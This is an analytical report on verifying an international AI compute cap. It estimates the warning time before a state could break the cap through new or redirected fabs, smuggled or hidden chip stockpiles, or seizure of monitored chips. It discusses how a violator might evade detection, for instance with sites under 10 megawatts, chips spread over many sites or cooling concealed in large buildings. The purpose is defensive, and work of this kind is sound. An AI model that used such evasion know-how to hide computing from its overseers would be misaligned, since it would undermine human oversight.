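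An analyst who took the original purchases as a sign of advanced production would have looked wrong while the machines stood idle. The alarm proved justified when the machines moved to SMIC, which expected them to help raise its 7-nanometre output from 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000 by the end of 2025. Observers should therefore keep track of idle equipment after an apparent false alarm.

### Cross-checks between suppliers

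A buyer can fairly easily give one supplier a false explanation, but would find it harder to give a dozen suppliers consistent ones, because the parts of an accelerator have to match in number and design. Inspectors who can see several suppliers' records can look for quantities that do not match.

The simplest check is a materials balance. In an invented case, a state declares 1.2 million accelerators a year with eight HBM stacks each:

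- The declared output needs 9.6 million stacks, or about 10.1 million if 5% are lost in packaging.
- Memory makers report that they delivered 13 million.
- Inspectors find 0.5 million in storage.
- That leaves 13 − 10.1 − 0.5 = 2.4 million stacks unexplained, enough for 300,000 accelerators.

Inspectors can do this check by adding up all deliveries to the country, whatever the buyers' names, so splitting an order among shell companies does not change the total. Spreading the order over several months does not change it either, provided they compare annual figures.

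Cross-checks can also reveal civilian cover. Before SMIC acquired the idle machines, it had more lithography capacity than it could use because it was short of etching, deposition and inspection machines. SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei fab in Dongguan held machines of these types. Each company's purchases could pass for poor planning on their own, but somebody who saw all four sets of records would have noticed that the surplus at the other three matched SMIC's shortage.

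IFP proposes a similar approach for export licences. It wants American officials to ask the seller about its stock, orders, prices and delivery dates, and then ask TSMC and the memory makers how full their production lines are and what else they would make with the same capacity. This is meant to show whether Chinese orders delay American ones, but the method would also suit a compute cap because it compares one company's account with information that only its suppliers have. IFP also suggests that a seller's failure to provide data could count against its application. Under a cap, the same failure could be grounds for an inspection.

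These checks work best when the suppliers are in several countries. A government could order its domestic memory maker and packaging firm to keep matching false records, and inspectors would then need to count parts inside the factories. Suppliers' reports would also miss anything delivered before reporting began, unless the agreement required suppliers to hand over older sales records.

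## Detecting the use of stockpiled chips

A state could break a compute cap with accelerators it already has, and suppliers' reports on new orders would not reveal this. It could openly take over chips in monitored data centres or run undeclared chips at a hidden site. Observers would have to look for other signs, such as a broken seal, an unexplained electricity load or a server that inspectors cannot find. Some of these signs appear only once the chips are running.

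### Openly seizing monitored chips

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how inspectors could monitor a country's accelerators if an agreement has worked as planned and almost all of them sit in registered data centres. The inspectors would have permanent access to the buildings, use tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power and network traffic, and rerun declared work to check that the owner described it honestly. If doubts remained, the operator would switch the chips off and the inspectors would check that they stayed off.

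A government could quickly end monitoring of its stockpiled chips by expelling the inspectors. The other parties would know within hours and could hardly mistake it for ordinary business. Tampering with cameras and seals may take longer to discover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspectors could check on site. Tamper-evident equipment reveals interference but does not prevent it. If an inspector visits once a month, a broken seal could go unnoticed for a month. A live video feed would shorten this to minutes, although a feed can also fail for innocent reasons.

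The alarm is clear but late, because the building already has power, cooling and a working network, and needs only different software to start a forbidden training run. The switch might take days, or a few weeks if the chips had been off for years and engineers had to replace failed parts. Both figures are guesses. Nuclear inspectors had more time when North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon in December 2002 and expelled the inspectors before the end of the month. The country did not test a nuclear weapon until October 2006, because it still had to separate plutonium and build a device.

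Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, since the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. This works against a company that breaks the rules, but not against a government that has seized the building and therefore controls the switch.

Locks on the chips might delay a violator. Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, four include kill switches, and three include firmware licences that expire unless renewed. With a 30-day licence, a seizure would yield at most 30 days of computing unless engineers broke the lock. But those engineers would have physical access to the chips and the support of a government, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around on-chip controls until researchers solve several hard security problems. A cruder option would be to store the network switches of idle data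 centres in another country. A violator would then have to buy new switches, and the order would be a commercial warning sign.

### What ownership records can show

Undeclared chips are harder to deal with, because inspectors first have to find them. Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it had identified the data centres housing only 15% of the total, or about three million. It looked only for large sites. (Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips, but the units may be H100-equivalents, because the total is close to the number of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's other work implies.)

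Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, though, because a government could order a well-known company to hide some of its chips.

Chips can also disappear from a known owner's sites without such an order. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of them at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

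A gap like this can appear years before anybody uses the chips, and inspectors can look for one cheaply if they have a register of serial numbers. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample. If a share *p* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is:

**chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 1.4% of registered chips are missing, checking 213 gives a 95% chance of finding a missing one. If 0.1% are missing, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. Either is a small job for an inspectorate, though a single missing chip might only mean poor bookkeeping. The method fails for chips that were never registered, such as smuggled ones, so Baker and colleagues expect existing chips to be a challenge.

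### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain outside China. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe 12 cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power: the missing Megaspeed chips, and $2.5 billion of servers that employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted. Prosecutors have not proved most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

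Epoch AI then guessed that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power had been detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the estimate more than any other input to this method. Before any other adjustment, 282,000 known H100-equivalents would mean a total of about 350,000 if investigators had detected 80%, and 2.8 million if they had detected 10%.

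The other method starts inside China, where reselling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who smuggle without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the diversion method.

The two results are close but not fully independent, because the same chips can appear in both sets of evidence. Earlier estimates add less support than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk figure builds on the think tank's, and Epoch AI modelled its resale calculation on the same work.

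Smuggled chips also may not be hidden from the Chinese government. Companies bought many of them for ordinary commercial use, so Beijing could find and declare them if it joined an agreement and wanted to comply. For other countries, the estimate roughly measures how many chips would be missing from their own records.

### How much could a state hide from a search?

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence that it had done so. This range is an 80% confidence interval from a model, and it assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before an agreement with the United States, does so competently, and faces competent American enforcement. The project's members describe their uncertainty as substantial.

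*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, says that the two governments could track down about 98.5% of existing chips, mainly through the chips' electricity use and chip companies' sales records.

Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 0.1% to 1.4% of that total had stayed hidden, the hidden stock would have been 22,000 to 308,000. The project's scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the same percentages would give 200,000 to 2.8 million. A later agreement would therefore leave a much larger hidden stock even if the search went equally well.

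The top of this range is less than half of the 3% that smugglers had probably moved to China by the end of 2025. The estimates can both be right, because Epoch AI counts all smuggled chips, including those that a later search might find, while the AI Futures Project estimates how many would stay hidden under much stricter enforcement. If American enforcement were no better than in 2024 and 2025, 1.4% would probably be too low.

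### Traces before the chips run

A stockpile in storage is very hard to see because it draws no power, gives off no heat and takes up little space. A hundred thousand H100s fit in 12,500 standard servers, and if each boxed server takes up a cubic metre, a warehouse of 2,500 square metres could hold them all in stacks five metres high. Satellites are no help in finding such a stockpile, so searchers have to rely on sales records, informants and inspections, but they can keep looking for years.

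Stockpiled chips leave more traces when the state prepares a site to run them. The timings in the table are judgements based on how data centres work.

| Trace | When it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in chip records | Before use, possibly by years | Misses chips that nobody registered |
| Construction and cooling equipment | Before use | Looks ordinary at small sites or beside a factory |
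| Network switches and cables | Before use, usually by months | Ordinary data centres buy them too |
| Staff and informants | Before and during use | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Inspectors expelled or seals broken | Hours to weeks before forbidden use | Covers monitored chips only |
| Electricity draw | During testing and use | The site may generate its own power |
| Heat | During testing and use | Other industries also produce it |

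Purchases of networking equipment are a useful sign that stockpiled chips are being put to use, because accelerators must be connected before they can train a large model. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a standard design in which 8,192 accelerators need 256 switches close to the servers and another 36 to link those switches together. At the same ratio, 10,000 accelerators would need about 310 switches near the servers and 44 to link them. A buyer with no declared data centre would have trouble explaining such an order, but a cloud company could add it to its normal purchases. There would also be no new order to detect if a state had stored the switches with the chips.

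Staff are a larger risk for the violator. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper for GPT-4, 529 in the one for Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. An agreement could offer rewards and protection to anyone who reported a hidden project, and inspectors could interview engineers and compare their answers.

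Nobody knows how well this would work against a government that chose a small group and watched it closely. Baker and colleagues expect fewer people to be involved as AI systems take over more of the engineering, though people would still have to build and repair the site.

### The ten-megawatt threshold

Cooling equipment is the main visible difference between a data centre and an ordinary building, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate a site's power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. This equipment is in place before the computers start, so it can give advance warning, but only if the site is large enough to stand out.

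Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of this size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers. This much cooling on such a small building is suspicious, because only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At one megawatt, a site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, it fits in a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning looks like that of millions of other buildings.

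The threshold also rests on a test of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a computer program for recognising data centres. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. With so small a sample, the true detection rate for smaller sites could still be as high as 53% (1 − 0.05^¼, for 95% confidence). The test set had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it cannot show where in that range detection starts to fail.

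Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. More importantly, the analysis assumes nobody is trying to hide. A violator could put the same chips in a building larger than 18,500 square metres. In the United States, 43% of buildings that large have a cooling tower, so one more would attract little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

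Better chips also increase the amount of compute that fits under the threshold. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's B200 provides about as much compute as 2.5 H100s, but it uses only about 1.4 times as much power as one H100. Ten megawatts of B200s would therefore provide roughly 17,500 H100-equivalents.

### Traces once the chips are running

Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, so an electricity company can easily see that a 10-megawatt customer is unusual. But it cannot see what the customer is computing, and many other sites draw similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, and paper mills, smelters and fabs run around the clock too. The violator can also avoid the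 electricity company by generating power on site, and a hostile government can refuse to share its utilities' records.

Satellites can detect a data centre's heat without the operator's permission, and SatVu advertises its thermal images as a way to tell when a data centre goes live. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company hopes to offer up to 20 images of a site per day in future. This would help analysts recognise activity sooner at a site they already suspected, but it would not give advance warning. SatVu also has a commercial interest in promoting the product.

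Other methods work only at close range. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even those underground, but somebody has to place the sensors near the site. Intercepting internet traffic is unlikely to reveal a training run, because most of the data moves between computers inside the building.

A running site also needs repairs. Teague and colleagues examine whether a state could avoid detection by putting data centres on the seabed, and conclude that it would more likely use an underground site or a disguised industrial building. The need for constant maintenance is one of the main obstacles to a seabed site. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day. Enough of them would need a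 technician that people and spare parts would have to keep arriving, and any of those people could reveal the site.

### A site built before the agreement

Most of the early traces disappear if the state finishes its hidden site before anyone starts looking. Suppose it completes the building in 2027, installs undeclared chips, tests them briefly and switches everything off. An agreement takes effect in 2028, and the state starts a forbidden training run in January 2030. The construction and networking orders would date from a widespread boom in data centre building, and no new traces would appear from 2028 until the end of 2029.

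The next sign is the electricity draw or the heat, and it appears as the chips start running. The lead time L for that sign is zero, so the warning time is:

**W = 0 − R = −R**

If observers take three months to identify the site, they identify it three months after the chips are first used. They can have advance warning only if they recognise the site from older evidence, such as missing chips, archived satellite images or a former employee's account. The search for the stockpile therefore has to begin when the agreement takes effect, or preferably before. A successful search removes the chips that the violator needs, whereas observers who wait for signs of use can only react.

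They may still be in time to interrupt a long training run. Four of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey set a fixed limit on training: 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100-equivalent, a hidden cluster would reach these limits in:

| Size of cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
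| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 11 hours | 6 weeks |

The bottom row assumes that all the chips work on one run, which would be difficult if they were in several places. Signs of use come too late for almost any cluster under the strictest limit. Under the loosest limit, an observer who identified a site with 100,000 chips within three months would still have more than six months to stop the run.

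### Spreading chips over many sites

A violator could avoid the 10-megawatt threshold by dividing its chips among small sites and linking them over the internet. Under the original MIRI draft, each site could stay just below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A MIRI researcher simulated such training by extrapolating from published experiments. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that he found a loophole in which a site could stay under the computing limit while having a lot of memory, which makes distributed training more efficient.

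MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of HBM per site, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, the limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would visit each one. A surprise inspection of a single site might also reveal its connections to the others.

MIRI concludes that such a network would very probably be discovered, but nobody has tested this, and MIRI is judging its own treaty. The argument is also weaker if the violator uses sites of a few megawatts instead of a few servers. A violator could divide 660,000 H100-equivalents among only 132 sites of 5,000 each, all too small for satellites to find reliably. Every site would exceed the legal limit, but inspectors would have to find one before they could establish a violation.

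### Does a stockpile lose its value?

The risk from a stockpile is limited, however, because its size is fixed, its chips wear out, and newer chips outperform them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new production, nobody can add to the stockpile, and the search needs to succeed only once. A production surge has no comparable limit. The ten EUV machines in the earlier example could support 1.2 million single-die accelerators a month in the middle case, almost twice the median estimate of the total that smugglers moved to China over two years.

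Chips probably wear out slowly, though. Little public data exists on how accelerators age. Teague and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's sealed underwater test failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. This suggests a failure rate on land of up to 4% a year, but those servers contained no AI accelerators, which run hotter. Even if 10% failed each year, 59% of the chips would still work after five years of constant use, and chips in storage should last longer.

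Meanwhile, better algorithms could make the remaining chips more useful. At the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier, a stockpile that lost 10% of its chips annually would become 2.7 times as effective each year (0.9 × 3). This gain depends on continued research and on the hidden project learning about it, so an agreement that restricted research would slow the gain.

The AI Futures Project is less worried about a small stockpile. It calculates in *Introducing Plan A* that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But in the plan, monitored data centres keep growing, so a hidden project falls further behind everyone else. The scenario's hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the 200 million in the world. If a cap had held the total at 20 million, the same stockpile would be 2.5%. A strict compute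 cap therefore removes one of the main reasons to expect old chips to become less important, because it also keeps the other parties from building newer ones.

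## Months of warning compared

A state that wanted to break a cap could build a new fab, install machines in an empty one, redirect a working fab, switch on a hidden stockpile, or seize chips that inspectors were monitoring. To compare these five routes, suppose the state wants 100,000 H100-equivalents running. That many could pass the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site of up to that size, and Scher and colleagues think larger sites are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw.

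The formula is still W = L − R, but the lead time L now ends when all 100,000 accelerators are running, rather than when the first few are.

### Somewhere to run the chips

New and stockpiled chips both need a building with power and cooling. A hundred thousand H100s would draw about 100 megawatts, and B200s with the same total computing power would draw about 57 megawatts.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the fastest frontier data centre completed so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site should take 12. The four-month build is probably xAI's Colossus, which the company says it built in 122 days inside an old factory to house 100,000 H100s. A gigawatt site is about ten times larger than this violator needs, so 12 months is a cautious upper estimate of the build time.

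A state can build the site while it makes the chips, so the slower of the two sets the lead time:

**L = the longer of the time to make and install the chips and the time to build the site**

A new fab takes more than two years to deliver chips, so even a site that takes 12 months to build would cause no delay. With a working fab and stored HBM, the first accelerators could be ready in five months. A 12-month site would then delay their use by seven months, adding the same amount of possible warning. If the chips are already stockpiled, the only lead time is the time needed to build the site, and there is none if the site is already finished.

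Neither build time comes from a secret project. A violator who had to disguise the cooling and generate power on site would probably need longer than xAI did.

### Lead times and recognition lags

The number of chips matters less than it might seem. Suppose a new line starts 4,000 wafers a month, the low end of TSMC's planned pilot run in Arizona, with 60 H100-sized dies on each. To get 100,000 working dies, it would need:

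- 3,300 wafers, or about one month, if half of the dies work
- 6,700 wafers, or about two months, if a quarter work
- 16,700 wafers, or about four months, if a tenth work

A large working fab could start that many wafers within weeks, but a shortage of memory might delay the finished accelerators. A hundred thousand of Huawei's 910C accelerators need about 800,000 HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues forecast that China's main memory maker would produce two million stacks a year, and at that rate 800,000 would take almost five months. The forecast now looks too high, so they would probably take longer.

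The table gives the lead times in months. Most come from the industry figures and past cases described earlier.

| Step | Short | Central | Long | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fab: construction to start of production | 21 | 30 | 44 | Averages for Taiwan and the United States; first Arizona fab |
| Existing shell: first machines to start of production | 13 | 18 | 24 | TSMC's plan and result in Arizona; central figure assumed |
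| Both: start of production to first running accelerators | 5 | 6 | 8 | Industry lead times; central figure assumed |
| Both: making the rest of the 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Calculated from assumed yields |
| Working fab: first order to first running accelerators | 5 | 9 | 10 | Industry lead times; Jensen Huang's estimate for the H20 |
| Working fab: making the rest of the 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Assumed; long figure from forecast Chinese HBM output |
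| Hidden stockpile: preparing the site | 0 | 4 | 12 | Zero if the site is ready; otherwise the build times Finke cites |
| Open seizure: restarting the chips | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | Assumed |

The estimates of recognition lag are less well supported, because they rest on a few cases that eventually became public. For all three production routes, the long lag assumes that outsiders notice nothing until a year after production starts, as happened with SMIC's mining chip.

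| Route | Short | Central | Long | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fab | 12 | 18 | 33 | Rumours about the Huawei-linked fabs; assumed; SMIC's mining chip |
| Existing shell | 1 | 10 | 25 | ASML's sales by country; China's EUV prototype; SMIC's mining chip |
| Working fab | 2 | 4 | 12 | Nvidia's H200 restart; teardown of Huawei's phone; SMIC's mining chip |
| Hidden stockpile | 1 | 3 | 6 | Assumed |
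| Open seizure | 0 | 0 | 1 | Expelled inspectors raise the alarm at once; a broken seal waits for a monthly visit (assumed) |

The 18-month figure for a new fab includes 12 to 15 months for the gas plant and scrubbers to appear, and a few more for analysts to agree on what is being built.

### The five results

For a new fab, the central lead time is 30 + 6 + 2 = 38 months. Subtracting a lag of 18 months leaves 20 months of warning. The low figures below combine the shortest lead time with the longest lag, and the high figures combine the longest lead time with the shortest lag. A negative number means others recognise the breach only after all 100,000 accelerators are running.

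| Route | Low | Central | High | Input that moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fab | −6 | 20 | 44 | Recognition lag (30 months) |
| Existing shell | −6 | 16 | 35 | Recognition lag (29 months) |
| Working fab | −7 | 6 | 13 | Recognition lag (10 months) |
| Hidden stockpile | −6 | 1 | 11 | Whether the site is ready (12 months) |
| Open seizure | −1 | 0.25 | 1 | State of the chips and frequency of checks (1 month each) |

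The last column shows how much the result changes when one input goes from its shortest to its longest value and the others stay at their central values. The low and high columns show the result if everything goes badly or well at once, and are not a confidence interval.

On all three production routes, warning time depends more on how soon observers recognise a surge than on how fast the factory is built, so an agreement gains more from helping them recognise it sooner than from slowing construction by a few months. People inside the project may be the best source of early warning. Scher and Thiergart think that secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect it. If an engineer reported a new fab six months after construction began, the central estimate of warning time would rise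 from 20 months to 32.

A violator can choose its route, so an agreement gives no more warning than the quickest route it leaves open. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China. If most of them sat in monitored data centres on Chinese territory, the central estimate of the warning time would be a week, even if others watched ASML's order book closely. Early signs of a new fab matter most when a state has few chips or when an agreement has put its chips out of reach. Scher and colleagues mention that an agreement could do this by keeping key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

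### Catching up with a paused rival

Whether a week or 20 months is enough depends on how quickly the violator can use its chips and how quickly others can respond. Gan's model of two paused countries turns this into a condition. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower draws level:

**D + ℓ < T**

D is the delay between the start of the secret work and its detection, ℓ is the time needed to respond, and T is the follower's catch-up time. If the agreed pause would end before D + ℓ has passed, the leader restarts when it ends anyway, so the remaining length of the pause replaces D + ℓ.

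The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because at first it advances mostly by copying what the leader already knows, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is:

**T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's copying speed divided by its own research speed when the leader stops. If u is 3.9 and δ is 13%, the result is ln(1 + 3.9) ÷ 0.13, or about 12 months.

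Gan takes the 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project and chooses the other values to match, so the figure is not a finding. The model's contribution is the decline as hardware accumulates, to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 after two. Detecting the work after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but too late a year into it.

Commercial signs can reveal a breach before the forbidden work begins. In Gan's terms, D is then negative and equal to −W, so the condition becomes ℓ < W + T. The time available to respond is the warning time plus the catch-up time:

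| Route | Central, start of pause | Central, after two years | Low, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fab | 32 | 26 | 0 |
| Existing shell | 28 | 22 | 0 |
| Working fab | 18 | 12 | −1 |
| Hidden stockpile | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Open seizure | 12 | 6 | 5 |

Open seizure gives the shortest warning in the central estimate but the longest in the low estimate. Its low estimate is longer because everyone knows about a seizure within a month, whereas a secret surge might go unrecognised until the follower has caught up.

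These totals probably understate the time if the violator has only 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, because Gan's follower is a whole national programme. But a rival that is six months behind and has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. If the danger is a single training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, catch-up time is irrelevant because the run takes hours.

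### What a response involves

A response has several parts. Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Scher and colleagues' draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. That exchange alone could use up the week of warning before seized chips were running again. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the other parties could request a challenge inspection, then would still have to agree on sanctions or something stronger.

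In Gan's example, even a short delay in responding makes cooperation stop being worthwhile months earlier. That point moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the response takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

The two proposals also call for different responses. Gan's leader restarts its own AI development, which a government might refuse to do if it thought a race could end in catastrophe. Gan tests this with the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of the danger. With those estimates, the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is worthwhile only from then until month 10.4. Scher and colleagues regard a restarted race as the disaster they want to prevent, so they would instead use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force against the violator's chips.

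Imperfect detection can still deter a breach. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32% chance of catching the violator in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But 68% of attempts would then succeed, which is too many if a single success would be catastrophic. To cut that to 10%, monitoring would have to expose a secret project after 5.2 months on average. The best monitoring that both countries would pay for would take 18 months on average, and 51% of attempts would still succeed. Gan invented the costs and benefits behind these percentages, but whatever the exact numbers, reliably stopping a determined government takes better monitoring than deterring most governments.

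### Notice periods

A state may also leave an agreement legally. Most treaties require advance notice, which gives the other parties a fixed amount of warning. The table lists examples collected by Finke and by Scher and colleagues, along with their own proposals.

| Agreement | Notice |
|---|---|
| New START, Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months |
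| START | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty, Paris Agreement | 1 year |
| Scher and colleagues' draft for AI | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

Finke bases the four months on data-centre construction. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a site. With a four-month notice period, members can leave and resume work by the time the fastest possible site is finished. The proposal therefore assumes that the chips already exist, and that members cannot reliably foresee or prevent the outsider's expansion. A training run at a lower legal limit would need a smaller site, which the outsider might finish sooner. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

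Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. Scher and colleagues want a year because the departing state would have to remove its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines from its territory, or make them permanently unusable, while inspectors watched. Other states could still act against it after it left.

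Such a clause works only if the departing state obeys it. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but changed its mind before the notice ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served nearly all of its notice in 1993. A state planning to seize monitored chips would have little reason to wait even a day. The clause would still make the breach easier to recognise, since a state that expelled inspectors without giving notice could not claim to be leaving legally.

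### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

To decide how often to check nuclear material, the IAEA starts with a significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium. It then estimates the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon's metal parts, and sets a detection goal of similar length. The table gives the commonly quoted figures beside rough equivalents for accelerators.

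| Nuclear material | Conversion time | Detection goal | Comparable position with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | About 1–3 weeks | 1 month | Monitored chips in a working data centre (days to weeks) |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | Dies and HBM in store (2–4 months) |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year | Working fab (5–10 months) |

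By this logic, inspectors could visit an empty fab building once a year, since machines installed the day after a visit would need at least 18 months to produce running accelerators. They would have to check a working fab every few months and watch monitored chips almost constantly.

Detection goals only loosely match conversion times, even for nuclear material. The one-month goal for separated plutonium is longer than the time needed to turn it into metal weapon parts, so an inspector could arrive after the parts were finished. The state would still have to assemble a working weapon. Seized accelerators need no comparable further step, so monthly checks that are tolerable for plutonium would be far too slow for accelerators.

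Better algorithms also let the same chips do more each year, whereas a kilogram of plutonium does not become more useful. An AI agreement that copied the IAEA's approach would have to keep lowering the quantity it treated as significant, and shorten its deadlines if hardware kept accumulating. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, or an earlier end to the pause.

### Whether to dismantle the chips and fabs

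Governments could try to lengthen the warning by getting rid of the hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest that rebuilding would then take a decade or more, and past lead times make this plausible. TSMC's chairman estimates that a new process and the capacity to use it take five to seven years. If the EUV machines were gone too, somebody would have to reinvent them, and ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. A state that kept the drawings and the engineers could rebuild faster, and one that settled for older DUV machines could rebuild faster still.

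Scher and colleagues nevertheless do not demand this. Their draft lets people keep using existing AI models, because they doubt that a longer breakout time is worth shutting off every AI chip. They expect inspectors to be able to track the chips and check how they are used. They also wanted an agreement that governments might sign, and admit that they may not have struck the best balance between benefits and drawbacks. Closing the fabs would affect phones as well as AI services, because the same production lines make phone processors.

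The case for dismantling chips and fabs rather than monitoring them is that it relies less on inspectors reacting in time. A monitored chip is safe only while its owner cooperates, and the central estimate of the warning time after a seizure is one week. A state with no chips or fabs would need longer than that to regain computing capacity.

Removing only the chips or only the fabs would give much less warning. If governments destroyed the chips but kept the fabs, a state could redirect a working fab, with about six months of warning in the central case. If they closed the fabs but kept the chips, a state could still seize the chips in a week. Removing both would still leave any hidden stockpile, so the decade of warning applies only to states without one.

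The draft's governing council could limit yearly AI chip production to what is needed for replacements and modest growth, so that nobody builds up enough spare capacity for a quick breakout. Only one other proposal among the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten survey includes production caps. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling machines for making AI chips would need the council's unanimous approval. The rule for machines is stricter because a chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can keep producing chips long after its owner has left the agreement.

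### A small hoard when others have little

The main strategic objection to dismantling is that it would make any hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 0.5% of the computing power in a world with 20 million. If governments destroyed all but a million, its share would rise to about 9%. If they destroyed every chip they could find, the project would have all the remaining computing power.

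The hidden project would also benefit from a long delay. If negotiations over how to restart AI development lasted ten years and the project made its algorithms ten times as efficient, its 100,000 chips would do the work of a million chips running today's algorithms. The other states could not quickly match it because they would have given up their own chips and the means to make more, so they would have to find the site and stop the project.

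Scher and colleagues' point about the absolute number of unmonitored chips partly addresses this. Destroying other people's chips does not bring a hidden project closer to building a superintelligence, which they think could kill everyone no matter who built it.

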